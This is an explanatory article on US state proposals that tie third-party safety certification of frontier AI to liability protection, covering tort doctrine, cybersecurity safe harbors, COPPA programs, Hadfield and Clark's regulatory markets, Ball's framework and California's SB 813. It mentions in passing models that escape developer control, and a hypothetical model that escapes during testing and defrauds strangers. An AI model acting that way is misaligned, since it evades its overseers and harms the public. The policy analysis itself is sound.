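# Third-party safety certification and liability protection for frontier AI under US state law

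## How AI liability works and what a safety certificate could change

In third-party safety certification, a body outside an AI company examines the company's systems and states whether they meet a safety standard. Since 2025, legislators in several US states have proposed tying such certificates to civil liability, the law under which an injured person can make someone else pay for the harm. The basic proposal is that a state approves private bodies, usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check AI systems. A developer can choose to undergo a check and in return gains some protection if it is later sued. The companies most often considered are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

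Liability protection can range from a complete bar on the lawsuit to a document that a jury may read and disregard. How much each version helps the defendant depends on what the injured person would have to prove without it.

### Negligence and strict liability

Most lawsuits over accidental injury are negligence claims, which are governed by state law. California's basic rule, section 1714 of the California Civil Code, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Lawyers usually divide the claim into duty, breach, causation and damage, meaning that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty to be careful and fell short of it, and that this failure caused a real injury. The judge decides whether a duty existed, and the jury decides the rest. Under the standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the plaintiff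 must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. To prove something here is to persuade the jury that it is more likely true than not. *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024) directs jurors to decide whether the defendant was negligent by comparing its conduct with the standard of care, which is the care a reasonably careful person would have taken in the same situation.

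Nearly all of this is open to argument for frontier AI, starting with duty. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Breach is no easier to determine, because there is little settled practice for judging whether a developer was careful. A certificate probably appeals to developers partly because it would give them something definite to point to.

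Negligence law compensates injured people, and the threat of paying damages gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis of the first California bill on AI certification, argues that immunity leaves injured people to absorb losses that were not their fault and weakens the incentive to plan carefully.

A plaintiff can also sue under strict product liability, which does not depend on whether the maker was careful. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018), William Kim was left quadriplegic after losing control of a 2005 Toyota pickup on a wet mountain road. He argued that the truck was defective because Toyota sold stability control, which brakes individual wheels to help a driver recover, only as an option. One of his experts estimated that fitting it to every truck would cost $300 to $350 each. A Toyota manager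 testified that no competitor fitted it to pickups as standard. The jury found for Toyota, and the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The court held that Toyota could not use industry practice to show that it had acted reasonably, because a product can match all its rivals and still be defective. Jurors could consider that practice only in judging whether the truck's design was as safe as it should have been, given the cost and feasibility of the alternatives.

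The burden of proof can also shift to the maker. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), which *Verdict* (2006) summarizes, the same court held that a plaintiff who relies on a comparison of risks and benefits must show that the product's design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is a considerable advantage over negligence for a plaintiff who has no access to the maker's engineering records.

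Courts have not settled whether AI plaintiffs can have that advantage, because strict liability applies to products and not to services. The early case that lawyers cite most is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal suit in Florida over a chatbot, but they disagree about what the judge decided in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, the court let the claims proceed by treating the chatbot as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open and adds that the case settled before the court reached the merits. The ruling is weak precedent on either reading because it came at the pleading stage. In the coordinated California cases over ChatGPT, OpenAI has described it as a "software based service". The National Law Review expects that label to be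 decisive if a court accepts it.

### What compliance with a standard proves today

Certificates already have some legal effect without a new statute, because courts have long dealt with defendants who say they followed the rules. The usual reference is section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute published in 1998 and that judges often consult. Under section 4, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the rule addresses. If a product complies, the jury may weigh that compliance but can still find the product defective. Courts take a similar view of compliance in negligence cases. The reasoning is that safety rules set a minimum, and a careful company will sometimes have to do more. Heavily regulated companies dislike this approach. Shook,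 Hardy & Bacon (2005), a law firm, complained that many states treat government requirements as just another factor that juries are free to disregard.

The Restatement's commentary allows exceptions. A court may treat compliance as decisive when the standard is recent and addresses the specific feature at issue, and when the process that produced it was fair, thorough and expert. Compliance deserves little or no weight if someone gave the agency false information or withheld information it needed. By that reasoning, a new certificate covering the exact safeguard that failed would be strong evidence, but it would count for almost nothing if its holder had hidden bad test results.

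Section 4 concerns rules that governments make. An IVO's standards would come from a state-approved private body, which makes them more like the industry standards discussed in *Kim*, but they would still be admissible for some purposes. In comments quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed the 2025 bill on the ground that if a verifier sets meaningful standards, a company can already argue that it fulfilled its duty of care by meeting them. This seems right, so a statute changes the outcome of lawsuits only to the extent that it gives the certificate more force than it would already have under existing law.

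### One lawsuit under five rules

Suppose a developer releases a model that an approved verifier has certified as safe against misuse for hacking. An attacker gets around the safeguards, uses the model to break into a hospital's network and shuts the hospital down for two days. A patient waits eleven hours for emergency surgery and suffers permanent brain damage. Nobody can find the attacker, so the patient sues the developer. Her best evidence is an internal message, sent three weeks before the release, in which an engineer warned that a simple trick defeated the safeguards.

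Without a special rule, the plaintiff must first persuade the judge that the developer owed a duty to people in her position. She must then prove to the jury that a careful developer would have fixed the flaw or delayed the release, and that this failure was a substantial factor in her injury. The developer will blame the attacker. In California, an intervening crime can be an affirmative defense to negligence, and FormsWorkflow's *California Jury Instructions* lists it as one, so the developer must prove that the crime cuts off its responsibility. If the court accepts that the model is a product, she can add a strict liability claim and invoke the *Barker* rule. The certificate goes into evidence, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

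The strongest protection a legislature could attach to the certificate is immunity or a complete affirmative defense, which defeats the claim even if the plaintiff proves everything she alleges. The developer would only have to prove that the certificate was in force on the day of the injury. The engineer's message would then help the plaintiff only if it satisfied an exception in the statute. California's SB 813 began in this form, with an exception for intentional misconduct. The message would probably not meet that exception, because knowing that a safeguard is weak is very different from intending to hurt a hospital patient.

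A legislature could instead create a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion that the court must draw from a proven fact unless the other side overcomes it. California law recognizes two kinds, and the stronger one shifts the burden of proof. Under that kind, once the developer proves that it held the certificate, the jury must find that it took due care unless the patient proves that it did not. The benefit to the developer is modest in a negligence case, because the patient already had to prove carelessness. The developer gains an instruction from the judge telling the jury to presume due care. It would gain much more if the legislature also raised the standard of proof the patient must meet, say to "clear and convincing" evidence.

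In strict liability, the effect of a presumption depends on its wording. A presumption of due care would not help the developer, because care is not at issue. A presumption that the model has no defect would reverse the burden of proof under *Barker*, so the patient rather than the developer would have to prove how the design's risks compare with its benefits.

The weaker kind of presumption only requires the plaintiff to produce evidence. Once the patient offers evidence from which a jury could find carelessness, such as the engineer's message, the presumption has no further effect on the trial. A plaintiff with no evidence of carelessness would lose, but she would have lost under the ordinary rules too. If such a presumption has practical value, it is earlier in the case, when the developer asks the judge to end the suit before trial and relies on the certificate. A patient whose lawyers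 had not yet obtained the message could then be in real difficulty.

Another option is to leave compensation alone and limit punitive damages, which juries add to punish the defendant. The patient would prove her case in the ordinary way and recover her medical costs, lost earnings and payment for her suffering. To win punitive damages in California, she would normally need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety, and the message might be evidence of it. Under a statutory limit, if the developer proved that it held the certificate, the patient would lose her claim to punitive damages or have them capped, perhaps with an exception if the developer had deceived the verifier. This is usually considered a modest protection because it leaves the main claim standing. A company that fears a single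 very large verdict might still prefer it to a presumption that one email can rebut.

The weakest rule only makes the certificate relevant evidence, without changing anyone's burden of proof. The developer shows it to the jury, and the patient shows the message and asks whether the verifier ever saw it. This is close to what courts would do without a statute, though an express provision might prevent a dispute over whether the jury can see the certificate. The rule could also hurt the developer, because a verifier's working papers may list weaknesses that the company then did not fix. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, provided this type of protection.

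### Testing, auditing and certifying

In the example so far, the certificate covers the model, but outside checks come in several forms, and the legal value of each depends on what the checkers examined.

Testing means examining how a model behaves. Specialists might try to make it write working attack code, or spend a week trying to get past its safeguards, known as red teaming. They report their findings but don't decide whether the model passes. The 2025 version of SB 813 called firms that do this work "security vendors" and kept them separate from the bodies that would issue certificates.

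An audit examines the company, comparing what the developer does with what the law or its own policy requires. An auditor might check whether the safety team ran the tests it promised, or who approved the release. California's 2026 laws use the word in this sense. According to Mondaq's summary, a covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. If the law mostly requires paperwork, a company can pass this kind of audit by keeping its paperwork in order and still sell a dangerous model.

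To certify a product, an approved body declares that a particular model meets its standard, normally on the basis of tests, audits or both. Developers keep changing their models, so certification, unlike a one-off test, requires somebody to decide when a changed model needs a new certificate. Bills can be unclear about what is being certified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee could not tell from the original SB 813 whether verifiers would certify developers, their models or both, and the bill's author agreed to an amendment limiting certification to specific models and applications.

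The distinction could determine which claim a document helps the developer defend against. An audit is evidence of the company's conduct, which is at issue in a negligence case. After *Kim*, such evidence is much less relevant in a strict liability case, where test results or a product certificate would be more useful. In the hospital case, a clean audit would help the developer argue that its release process was responsible, but it would do little to show that the benefits of a model with a broken safeguard outweighed its risks.

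### The duties that already exist

Two state laws already impose safety duties on frontier developers, with or without a certificate. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers above the revenue threshold to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to report on their risk assessments when they release a model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, rewritten in 2026 through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January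 1, 2027 with much the same duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act also required a third-party audit, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Neither law protects a developer that does hire an outside evaluator from liability. The duties in both laws add to those in other law and do not limit any existing right or remedy. New York's law also leaves a large developer free to argue that another person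 or factor was responsible for the harm.

The hospital patient would get little direct help from these laws. Only the attorney general can collect the penalties, and both statutes set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the laws would not affect her negligence claim, and if the developer had published a framework, her lawyers could compare its promises about safeguards with the engineer's message.

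## Before 2025: safe harbors in other fields and the idea of licensed private regulators

SB 53 and the RAISE Act give developers no protection in court for submitting to outside checks. Legislatures had already offered such protection in other fields, mostly to companies that hold personal data. This kind of rule, called a safe harbor, protects a party from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions.

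### Cybersecurity laws in Ohio, Utah and Connecticut

When hackers steal customers' records, the customers often sue the company that held them, alleging careless security. Ohio gave companies a defense to such suits in the Ohio Data Protection Act, which Governor John Kasich signed in August 2018, according to *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a client alert from the law firm Vorys. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business has an affirmative defense if it maintains and follows a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. The listed frameworks include one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and another from the International Organization for Standardization. A business already subject to certain federal security rules,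 as hospitals are for patient records, can qualify by following those instead. When a framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

The defense covers only tort claims (civil claims for wrongs other than breach of contract) alleging that poor security led to the data breach. A customer whose contract promised good security could still sue for breach of contract.

No agency or private body approves the security program in advance. A company that is sued can raise the defense, but must prove that its program conformed to the framework and suited its size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. The two sides would have had a similar argument anyway about whether the company was careful, so the defense probably reduces litigation less than the term "safe harbor" suggests. It still helps a company that can prove conformity, because the claim then fails even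 if a careful competitor would have done more.

Utah followed in March 2021, the second state to do so, according to *Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies* (2021), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley. The Utah Code's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) is broader than Ohio's law. It covers more than tort claims, and it adds separate defenses to claims that a company responded badly to a breach or failed to notify the people affected. A company can also qualify without following an outside framework if its program meets the statute's own requirements, which include staff training and regular risk assessments. If a contract selects Utah law, the act is meant to apply as far as possible to suits in other states.

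A Utah company loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedies within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. A risk assessment does not count as notice, presumably because companies would otherwise avoid looking for weaknesses. However, this exception also rewards companies for labeling their warnings as risk assessments. If a similar rule applied to the hospital case, the engineer's message might defeat the developer's defense. The developer would reply that the message was part of a risk assessment, or that three weeks was not enough time to fix the flaw.

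Connecticut legislators replaced the affirmative defense in an earlier version of the state's 2021 cybersecurity bill with a weaker protection, a bar on punitive damages, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Connecticut Cybersecurity Bill Prohibiting Punitive Damages for Businesses Advances in State Legislature*. The bar does not apply if the company's security failure resulted from gross negligence or from willful or wanton conduct, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021). Courts generally reserve punitive damages for roughly that kind of conduct, so the exception seems to cover most of the cases in which the protection would matter. The state's business community still supported the law, according to the Connecticut governor's office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Strengthening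 Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* (2021).

The Ohio act was intended to give organizations a legal incentive, according to Vorys, but it is hard to tell how much these laws changed companies' behavior. Ohio and Utah don't require companies to register their programs, so neither state has a ready count of adopters. Some companies that qualify would have done the same work without the law. An Ohio hospital gets the defense for following federal rules it already had to follow, and a retailer may adopt the NIST framework because a large customer insists on it. Court records also offer limited evidence, because most tort suits are dismissed or settled, often before a judge has to decide whether a defense applies.

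### Private overseers for children's privacy

The cybersecurity laws have no equivalent of an independent verification organization. A closer precedent is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), a federal law that requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, but an industry group or other private body can ask the FTC to approve its own program. Under the current rule, in the eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, the program must give children substantially the same protection as the federal rule, or more. It must also review every member's practices at least once a year and discipline members that fall short.

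In return, the FTC treats a company that follows the program's guidelines as complying with most of the federal rule. When it approved a program run by Aristotle International in 2012, the FTC explained that a program's review and discipline would usually replace a formal investigation. This protects companies from government enforcement but has little bearing on private lawsuits, since COPPA doesn't give families a right to sue. The program is therefore better evidence about private oversight than about the effects of a liability shield.

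Its record is poor. One program, run by the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), expelled the games company Miniclip in 2015. Miniclip went on claiming membership until mid-2019, according to the FTC, which brought a case in 2020. Commissioner Rohit Chopra supported the case but complained that the public never learned when programs expelled their members. He warned that if the FTC was also slow to find out, the five-year limit on civil penalties could expire before it acted. Chopra also objected that approval effectively lasted for life and that affiliates of the programs sold consulting services.

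In 2021, two decades after the rule took effect, Aristotle became the first program to lose its place on the approved list. The FTC had warned it that it might not be monitoring its members adequately, and found its response unsatisfactory. Aristotle withdrew after FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. Samuel Levine, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, saw a clear conflict of interest in overseers that depend on fees from the companies they police.

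*Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence from outside the agency. The study ran automated tests on 5,855 of the most popular free children's Android apps and found that most were potentially violating COPPA, mainly because of code their developers had taken from other companies. Safe harbor membership had no observable effect on whether apps complied. The tests identified only possible violations, which a court might not have upheld, and the comparison cannot show how the certified apps would have behaved without certification. Still, a program that reviewed each member carefully every year should have produced some visible difference.

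The FTC tightened its supervision of the programs in 2025. The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires each program to publish a list of the services it has certified, and to send the agency consumer complaints about violations and an account of each disciplinary action. The FTC expects the additional reports to make the programs easier to monitor. It decided not to make programs publish their assessments of members, reasoning that assessments can contain trade secrets and that publicity might discourage reviewers from recording problems. It also decided against new conflict-of-interest rules, although one commenter had pointed out that every program has a reason to want more members.

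### Underwriters Laboratories

Safety certification has also worked without any legal protection. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers, tests electrical goods and many other products against published safety standards. A manufacturer submits samples and pays for the tests. If the product passes, the manufacturer can put the UL mark on it, and inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check that the goods made there match the samples.

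No general federal law requires a toaster to carry the UL mark. Manufacturers pay for it because retailers and insurers often ask for it and because local electrical codes often call for certified equipment. For certain kinds of equipment, federal workplace safety rules also require employers to use products that a recognized laboratory has approved, and UL competes with other laboratories for that work.

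Someone hurt by a UL-certified heater can still sue its maker, and certifiers can be sued too. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The court held that a company that endorses a product for its own profit can owe buyers a duty to take care in doing so.

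UL shows that companies will pay for certification that gives them no legal immunity when their customers and insurers want it. A heater leaves the factory in its final form, and UL can test it by overloading it until it catches fire. This method is harder to copy for frontier AI because developers update their models constantly and much of the danger comes from people looking for ways around the safeguards.

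### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private companies to regulate AI comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a preprint by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University. Hadfield and Clark expanded the argument in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and the law journal *Jurimetrics* published a revised version in 2026.

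They start with two problems with how technology is usually regulated. Legislators and agencies struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements, and AI changes faster than they can write rules. Industry standards bodies have the technical skill but no democratic authority, which matters because many AI standards involve political choices. Engineers can agree that boilers should not explode, but they have no special authority to decide what counts as unfair discrimination in hiring.

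Hadfield and Clark propose dividing regulation between the government and private regulators. The government sets the required result, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. To get a license, private regulators must show that their methods achieve that result. Every company in the regulated field must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose among them and switch. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the company and can impose fines. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a license.

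The regulators compete for customers on cost and efficiency. The license requirement is meant to keep them from competing on leniency, since a lax regulator would miss the government's targets and lose its license. Hadfield and Clark also expect the prospect of profit to attract investment in better tools for testing and monitoring AI, which they think governments are poorly equipped to invent.

One of Hadfield and Clark's examples concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of frontier models must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license companies whose testing justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. This is a harder case than self-driving cars, where the government can compare regulators by counting crashes. The government can't wait for biological attacks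 to learn which regulator was lax, so the panel has to judge the testing directly. That requires much of the technical expertise whose scarcity in government was a reason for the proposal. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit experts.

Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge other ways the scheme could fail. If only two or three companies develop a type of AI, there may be too little business to keep several regulators competing, and frontier AI is close to that situation. Private regulators might also help their customers cheat, and governments might not pay for adequate supervision. As examples, they cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the underfunded federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

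Protection from lawsuits is no part of the basic design. Companies hire a regulator because the law requires it.

### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators but drops the requirement to hire one. Ball names their work as one of his main inspirations. He was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, and a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored California's first bill.

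In Ball's framework, a government commission licenses private bodies that publish safety and security standards. A developer can apply to one of these bodies for certification, and the body audits it once a year. While it is certified, the developer has a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm that others cause by misusing its models. It loses that protection if its own conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. People could still sue under civil rights and consumer protection statutes, or in tort over the developer's own use of a model, for instance if a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded strangers.

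In the hospital case, the attacker's misuse would trigger this safe harbor. The patient could no longer win by proving ordinary carelessness. She would have to show that releasing the model three weeks after the engineer's warning was reckless or grossly negligent, and she might succeed.

Ball's case for the safe harbor rests on a comparison with other basic technologies. People defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company, and nobody sues the power company over a customer's misuse of electricity. He argues that liability for misuse would be even harder to limit for AI, because courts ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and almost anything a person might do with a general-purpose intelligence is foreseeable in some sense. Lawyers would also tend to sue the richest company involved, however small its part in the harm. And the first real safety standards would come from judges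 and juries without technical expertise, in whatever order cases arrived.

The last point is persuasive, since early verdicts could easily conflict. The comparison with phones and electricity is weaker. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country. Their treatment supports a shield for AI developers only if something comparably serious replaces lawsuits, and a voluntary certificate probably would not be enough.

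Ball's proposal is meant to discourage developers from looking for the most lenient certifier. If the commission revokes a private body's license for negligence, every developer that the body certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a body with careless customers. Ball concedes that the penalty is severe, and a commission might hesitate to use it if most of the industry relied on the same certifier.

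### Why the voluntary version depends on the liability term

Hadfield and Clark's scheme makes regulation mandatory for developers, while Ball's lets each developer decide whether the benefits outweigh the burdens. The burdens include fees, staff time, any safety work the standard requires, and the risk that an audit creates a written record of the company's weaknesses. The main benefit is fewer or smaller payments to injured people.

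Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million a year to settle misuse claims, and certification would cost it $10 million a year. A safe harbor that eliminated nine tenths of those payments would save $36 million, so the developer would seek certification. A rebuttable presumption of due care might change the outcome only in cases that account for a tenth of the payments, saving $4 million. The developer would then forgo certification unless it had some other value.

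This makes compromise difficult, because each change that preserves more of an injured person's claim also makes certification less attractive. In a mandatory scheme, legislators could preserve the whole claim without losing participants. Ball considers weaker versions in which the full safe harbor might apply only to incidents below a threshold, perhaps $500 million in property damage, with a presumption of reasonable care above it. A presumption could also replace the safe harbor altogether, but he expects that some companies might then decline to join.

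The incentive also depends on how courts would treat developers without the safe harbor. Protection from claims by victims of misuse is worth very little if judges decide that developers generally owe them no duty, but a great deal if courts start awarding large sums. In 2025 nobody knew which would happen. That uncertainty may have made protection attractive to some developers, although a company confident of winning in court would have had little reason to pay for certification.

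Ball calls protection from tort suits the primary incentive, but he also expects certification to improve a developer's reputation, especially with corporate customers in regulated industries. UL's history gives that expectation some support, but UL was backed by insurers and local electrical codes. Without similar pressure, a voluntary AI scheme would probably attract developers mainly through its liability protection.

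Ball presents the voluntary design as a market test in which companies choose between private governance and the existing tort system. The test is flawed because the people who might be injured have no part in the choice. A developer could choose certification because its standards are better than any a court would produce, or because the developer would pay less in damages, and an observer couldn't tell which from the decision to join.

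### The veto of SB 1047

California had tried to make safety requirements mandatory before Ball's paper appeared. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, applied to developers of the largest and most expensive models. It would have required them to write and follow safety plans, to be able to shut a model down, and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Starting in 2026, it would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. Ball criticizes the bill as an attempt to use negligence law to make developers liable for their customers' misuse.

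Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

After the veto, ordinary negligence law still applied to frontier developers, but no statute defined what reasonable care required of them. The state had not decided whether to require outside audits, who would set the audit standards, or whether passing an audit should give a developer any protection from lawsuits.

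## Spring 2025: California's first bill and its immunity for certified AI

California returned to the idea of outside checks in March 2025, six months after the veto. A working group on frontier AI, formed at Newsom's request, recommended more transparency and said developers needed third-party assessments. A week later, state senator Jerry McNerney announced SB 813 and presented it as a way to get both, according to his office's *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*.

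On March 26 McNerney replaced the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), which since February had dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep client records. Under the new text, the attorney general would approve private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). An MRO's certification of an AI product would defeat almost any lawsuit over injuries the product caused. The bill set no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a start-up with a photo-sorting app could seek a certificate on the same terms as OpenAI.

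### How an MRO would gain and lose its status

Any private entity could apply to become an MRO. McNerney's office described the MROs as nonprofits, but the bill did not require them to be. The attorney general had to decide whether an applicant's plan "ensures acceptable mitigation of risk", considering its staff's qualifications, the rigor of its proposed testing methods, its plan for developing measurable standards, its independence from the AI industry, and whether it served a particular part of the market.

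The plan had to cover ten subjects. The most important was how the MRO would audit models and applications, before and after release, to verify that developers had used "heightened care" and followed best practices. The applicant also had to explain its approach to several severe risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "malign persuasion", and models that act on their own or escape the developer's control. It had to say how long a certificate would last and which technical changes would require a new one. The plan also had to address incident reports from developers, whistleblower protection, and what would happen if a developer stopped complying after certification.

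For most of these subjects, the bill required only "an approach", without specifying what the approach had to achieve. Hadfield and Clark's design relies on the government to set a specific result, but the only result the bill set was "acceptable" risk, which it left undefined. The attorney general could not modify a plan but was required ("shall") to designate at least one MRO, so if every application was weak, the state apparently had to accept one of them as written.

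A designation lasted three years, and the MRO could then apply for another. The attorney general could revoke it earlier on any of five grounds:

- The plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The MRO systematically failed to follow it.
- A material change compromised the MRO's independence from the industry.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- A model or application it had certified caused "a significant harm".

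The bill did not say what happened to existing certificates after a revocation, so it might not have given developers the same reason to avoid careless certifiers as Ball's framework does.

Each year, an MRO would have to audit its own independence by examining its board, funding sources, resources and the role of civil society representatives in its work, then report the findings to the attorney general. It would also have to send the attorney general and the Legislature an annual report on its certifications. The attorney general would therefore rely mainly on an MRO's own reports for information about it.

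At the bill's hearing on April 29, state senator Akilah Weber Pierson asked why McNerney had chosen the attorney general's office, which might lack the technical expertise. McNerney replied that it would oversee the MROs' governance and leave technical decisions to them, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025). He said his own office had considered other agencies and that this was perhaps "the least bad place to put it". He expected fees to pay for the extra staff.

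### What the certificate would do in court

Under the bill, a defendant sued for personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model or application had an affirmative defense if an MRO had certified the product at the time of the plaintiff's injuries. The defense did not apply to claims of intentional misconduct by the defendant.

SB 813's defense was much broader than Ball's safe harbor. It protected developers from liability for their own mistakes as well as other people's misuse, and it made no exception for recklessness. Because it applied to injury claims of every kind, it covered both negligence and strict product liability.

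A defendant would have had much less to prove than under Ohio's cybersecurity law, because the certificate would have replaced proof that the defendant had actually met a standard. The text had no separate exception for a developer that had withheld bad test results from the MRO. The defense covered only bodily injury and property damage, so people could still have sued over purely financial losses or discrimination.

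The bill also did not specify which defendants could use the immunity. A developer could, but so could a business that bought the certified product, and perhaps even the MRO, if an injured person sued it for careless certification.

### The Judiciary Committee's analysis

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff gave the most detailed criticism of the bill in *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), written for the April hearing. They called independent evaluation "a strong policy aim" and suggested that a certificate might be reward enough if customers and government purchasers trusted it. They objected to adding what they described as near total immunity.

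The staff's main example was a certified AI application for self-driving vehicles. The developer sells it to a fleet company, which notices serious safety problems but puts the vehicles on public streets anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family can't recover damages from the developer or the fleet company. The MRO may lose its designation, and the staff thought the only party left to sue might be the attorney general, who had designated the MRO.

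The family's lawyers could then argue only that knowingly sending out dangerous vehicles was intentional misconduct, which the bill didn't define. The staff thought that standard would be extremely hard to meet, and they were probably right, since the company didn't intend its taxis to kill anyone.

The developer in this example at least did something to earn its protection by submitting to the MRO's audit. The fleet company did nothing to earn it and made no promises to the MRO, and the only certificate the MRO could revoke was the developer's. The bill might even have discouraged the fleet company from looking for problems, because, as the staff pointed out, a company that investigated a certified product could create evidence that it had caused harm knowingly. This objection applies however good the MROs are, because even a perfect audit of the software can't show whether a fleet operator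 will ignore warnings later.

The staff's second example involved companion chatbots. SB 243, another 2025 bill, proposed to let families sue when a chatbot's operator broke the bill's safety rules. If an MRO had certified a chatbot that encouraged users to commit suicide, SB 813 would restrict the families' claims.

The staff also warned of a race to the bottom, because MROs would compete for developers' business and could attract clients by asking less of them. According to the bill's findings, the result would instead be a "race to the top for transparency and safety". Revocation was the bill's only penalty for any misconduct by an MRO, and the staff doubted that the attorney general could monitor the MROs continuously. The record of the children's privacy programs supports the staff's prediction more than the bill's, although the agency overseeing those programs had more relevant experience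 than the attorney general.

It is less clear how much certifiers would have competed. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, told the staff that probably only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify as an MRO. With so few certifiers, developers would have had less opportunity to shop around. But the attorney general would have found it harder to revoke a designation if doing so left hundreds of certified products without a certifier.

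Finally, the staff compared SB 813 with the vetoed SB 1047. SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for every covered developer, and developers that met it would still have faced ordinary liability. Under SB 813, the MRO's standard would in effect have been a maximum, because a developer that met it would have had little financial reason to do more.

### Opposition from industry

The companies that stood to gain the immunity did not support the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

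The Chamber of Commerce wanted the approving body to have technical expertise, which it thought the attorney general's office lacked. It also asked for objective criteria for what counted as "significant harm", "heightened care" or an "incident report". Developers paying for legal certainty would not want their certifier to lose its designation over an undefined term.

Both groups complained that industry would have too little say. TechNet feared the standards would be "overly academic" and overlook companies' internal testing. It preferred to build on existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the American National Standards Institute, which it said California's air quality and motor vehicle agencies had used successfully.

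The bill did not exclude people from industry. It required the attorney general to consider an applicant's independence, without saying how much independence was enough. At the hearing, McNerney said he had deliberately included industry experts alongside academics and nonprofits. His answer may have reassured TechNet, but it also made the independence requirement look weaker. Almost any change that satisfied one group of opponents on this point would have worried the other.

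None of the industry objections that the staff quoted concerned the immunity itself. Developers may not have valued it much. Technology companies had so far been fairly well shielded from tort law, as Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder and chief strategy officer, acknowledged in *Private Governance*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview he gave with Hadfield later in 2025.

### Opposition from consumer groups

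The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the immunity would matter most when the MRO had done its job badly, because the bill would take away the injured person's claim even if the standards were poor.

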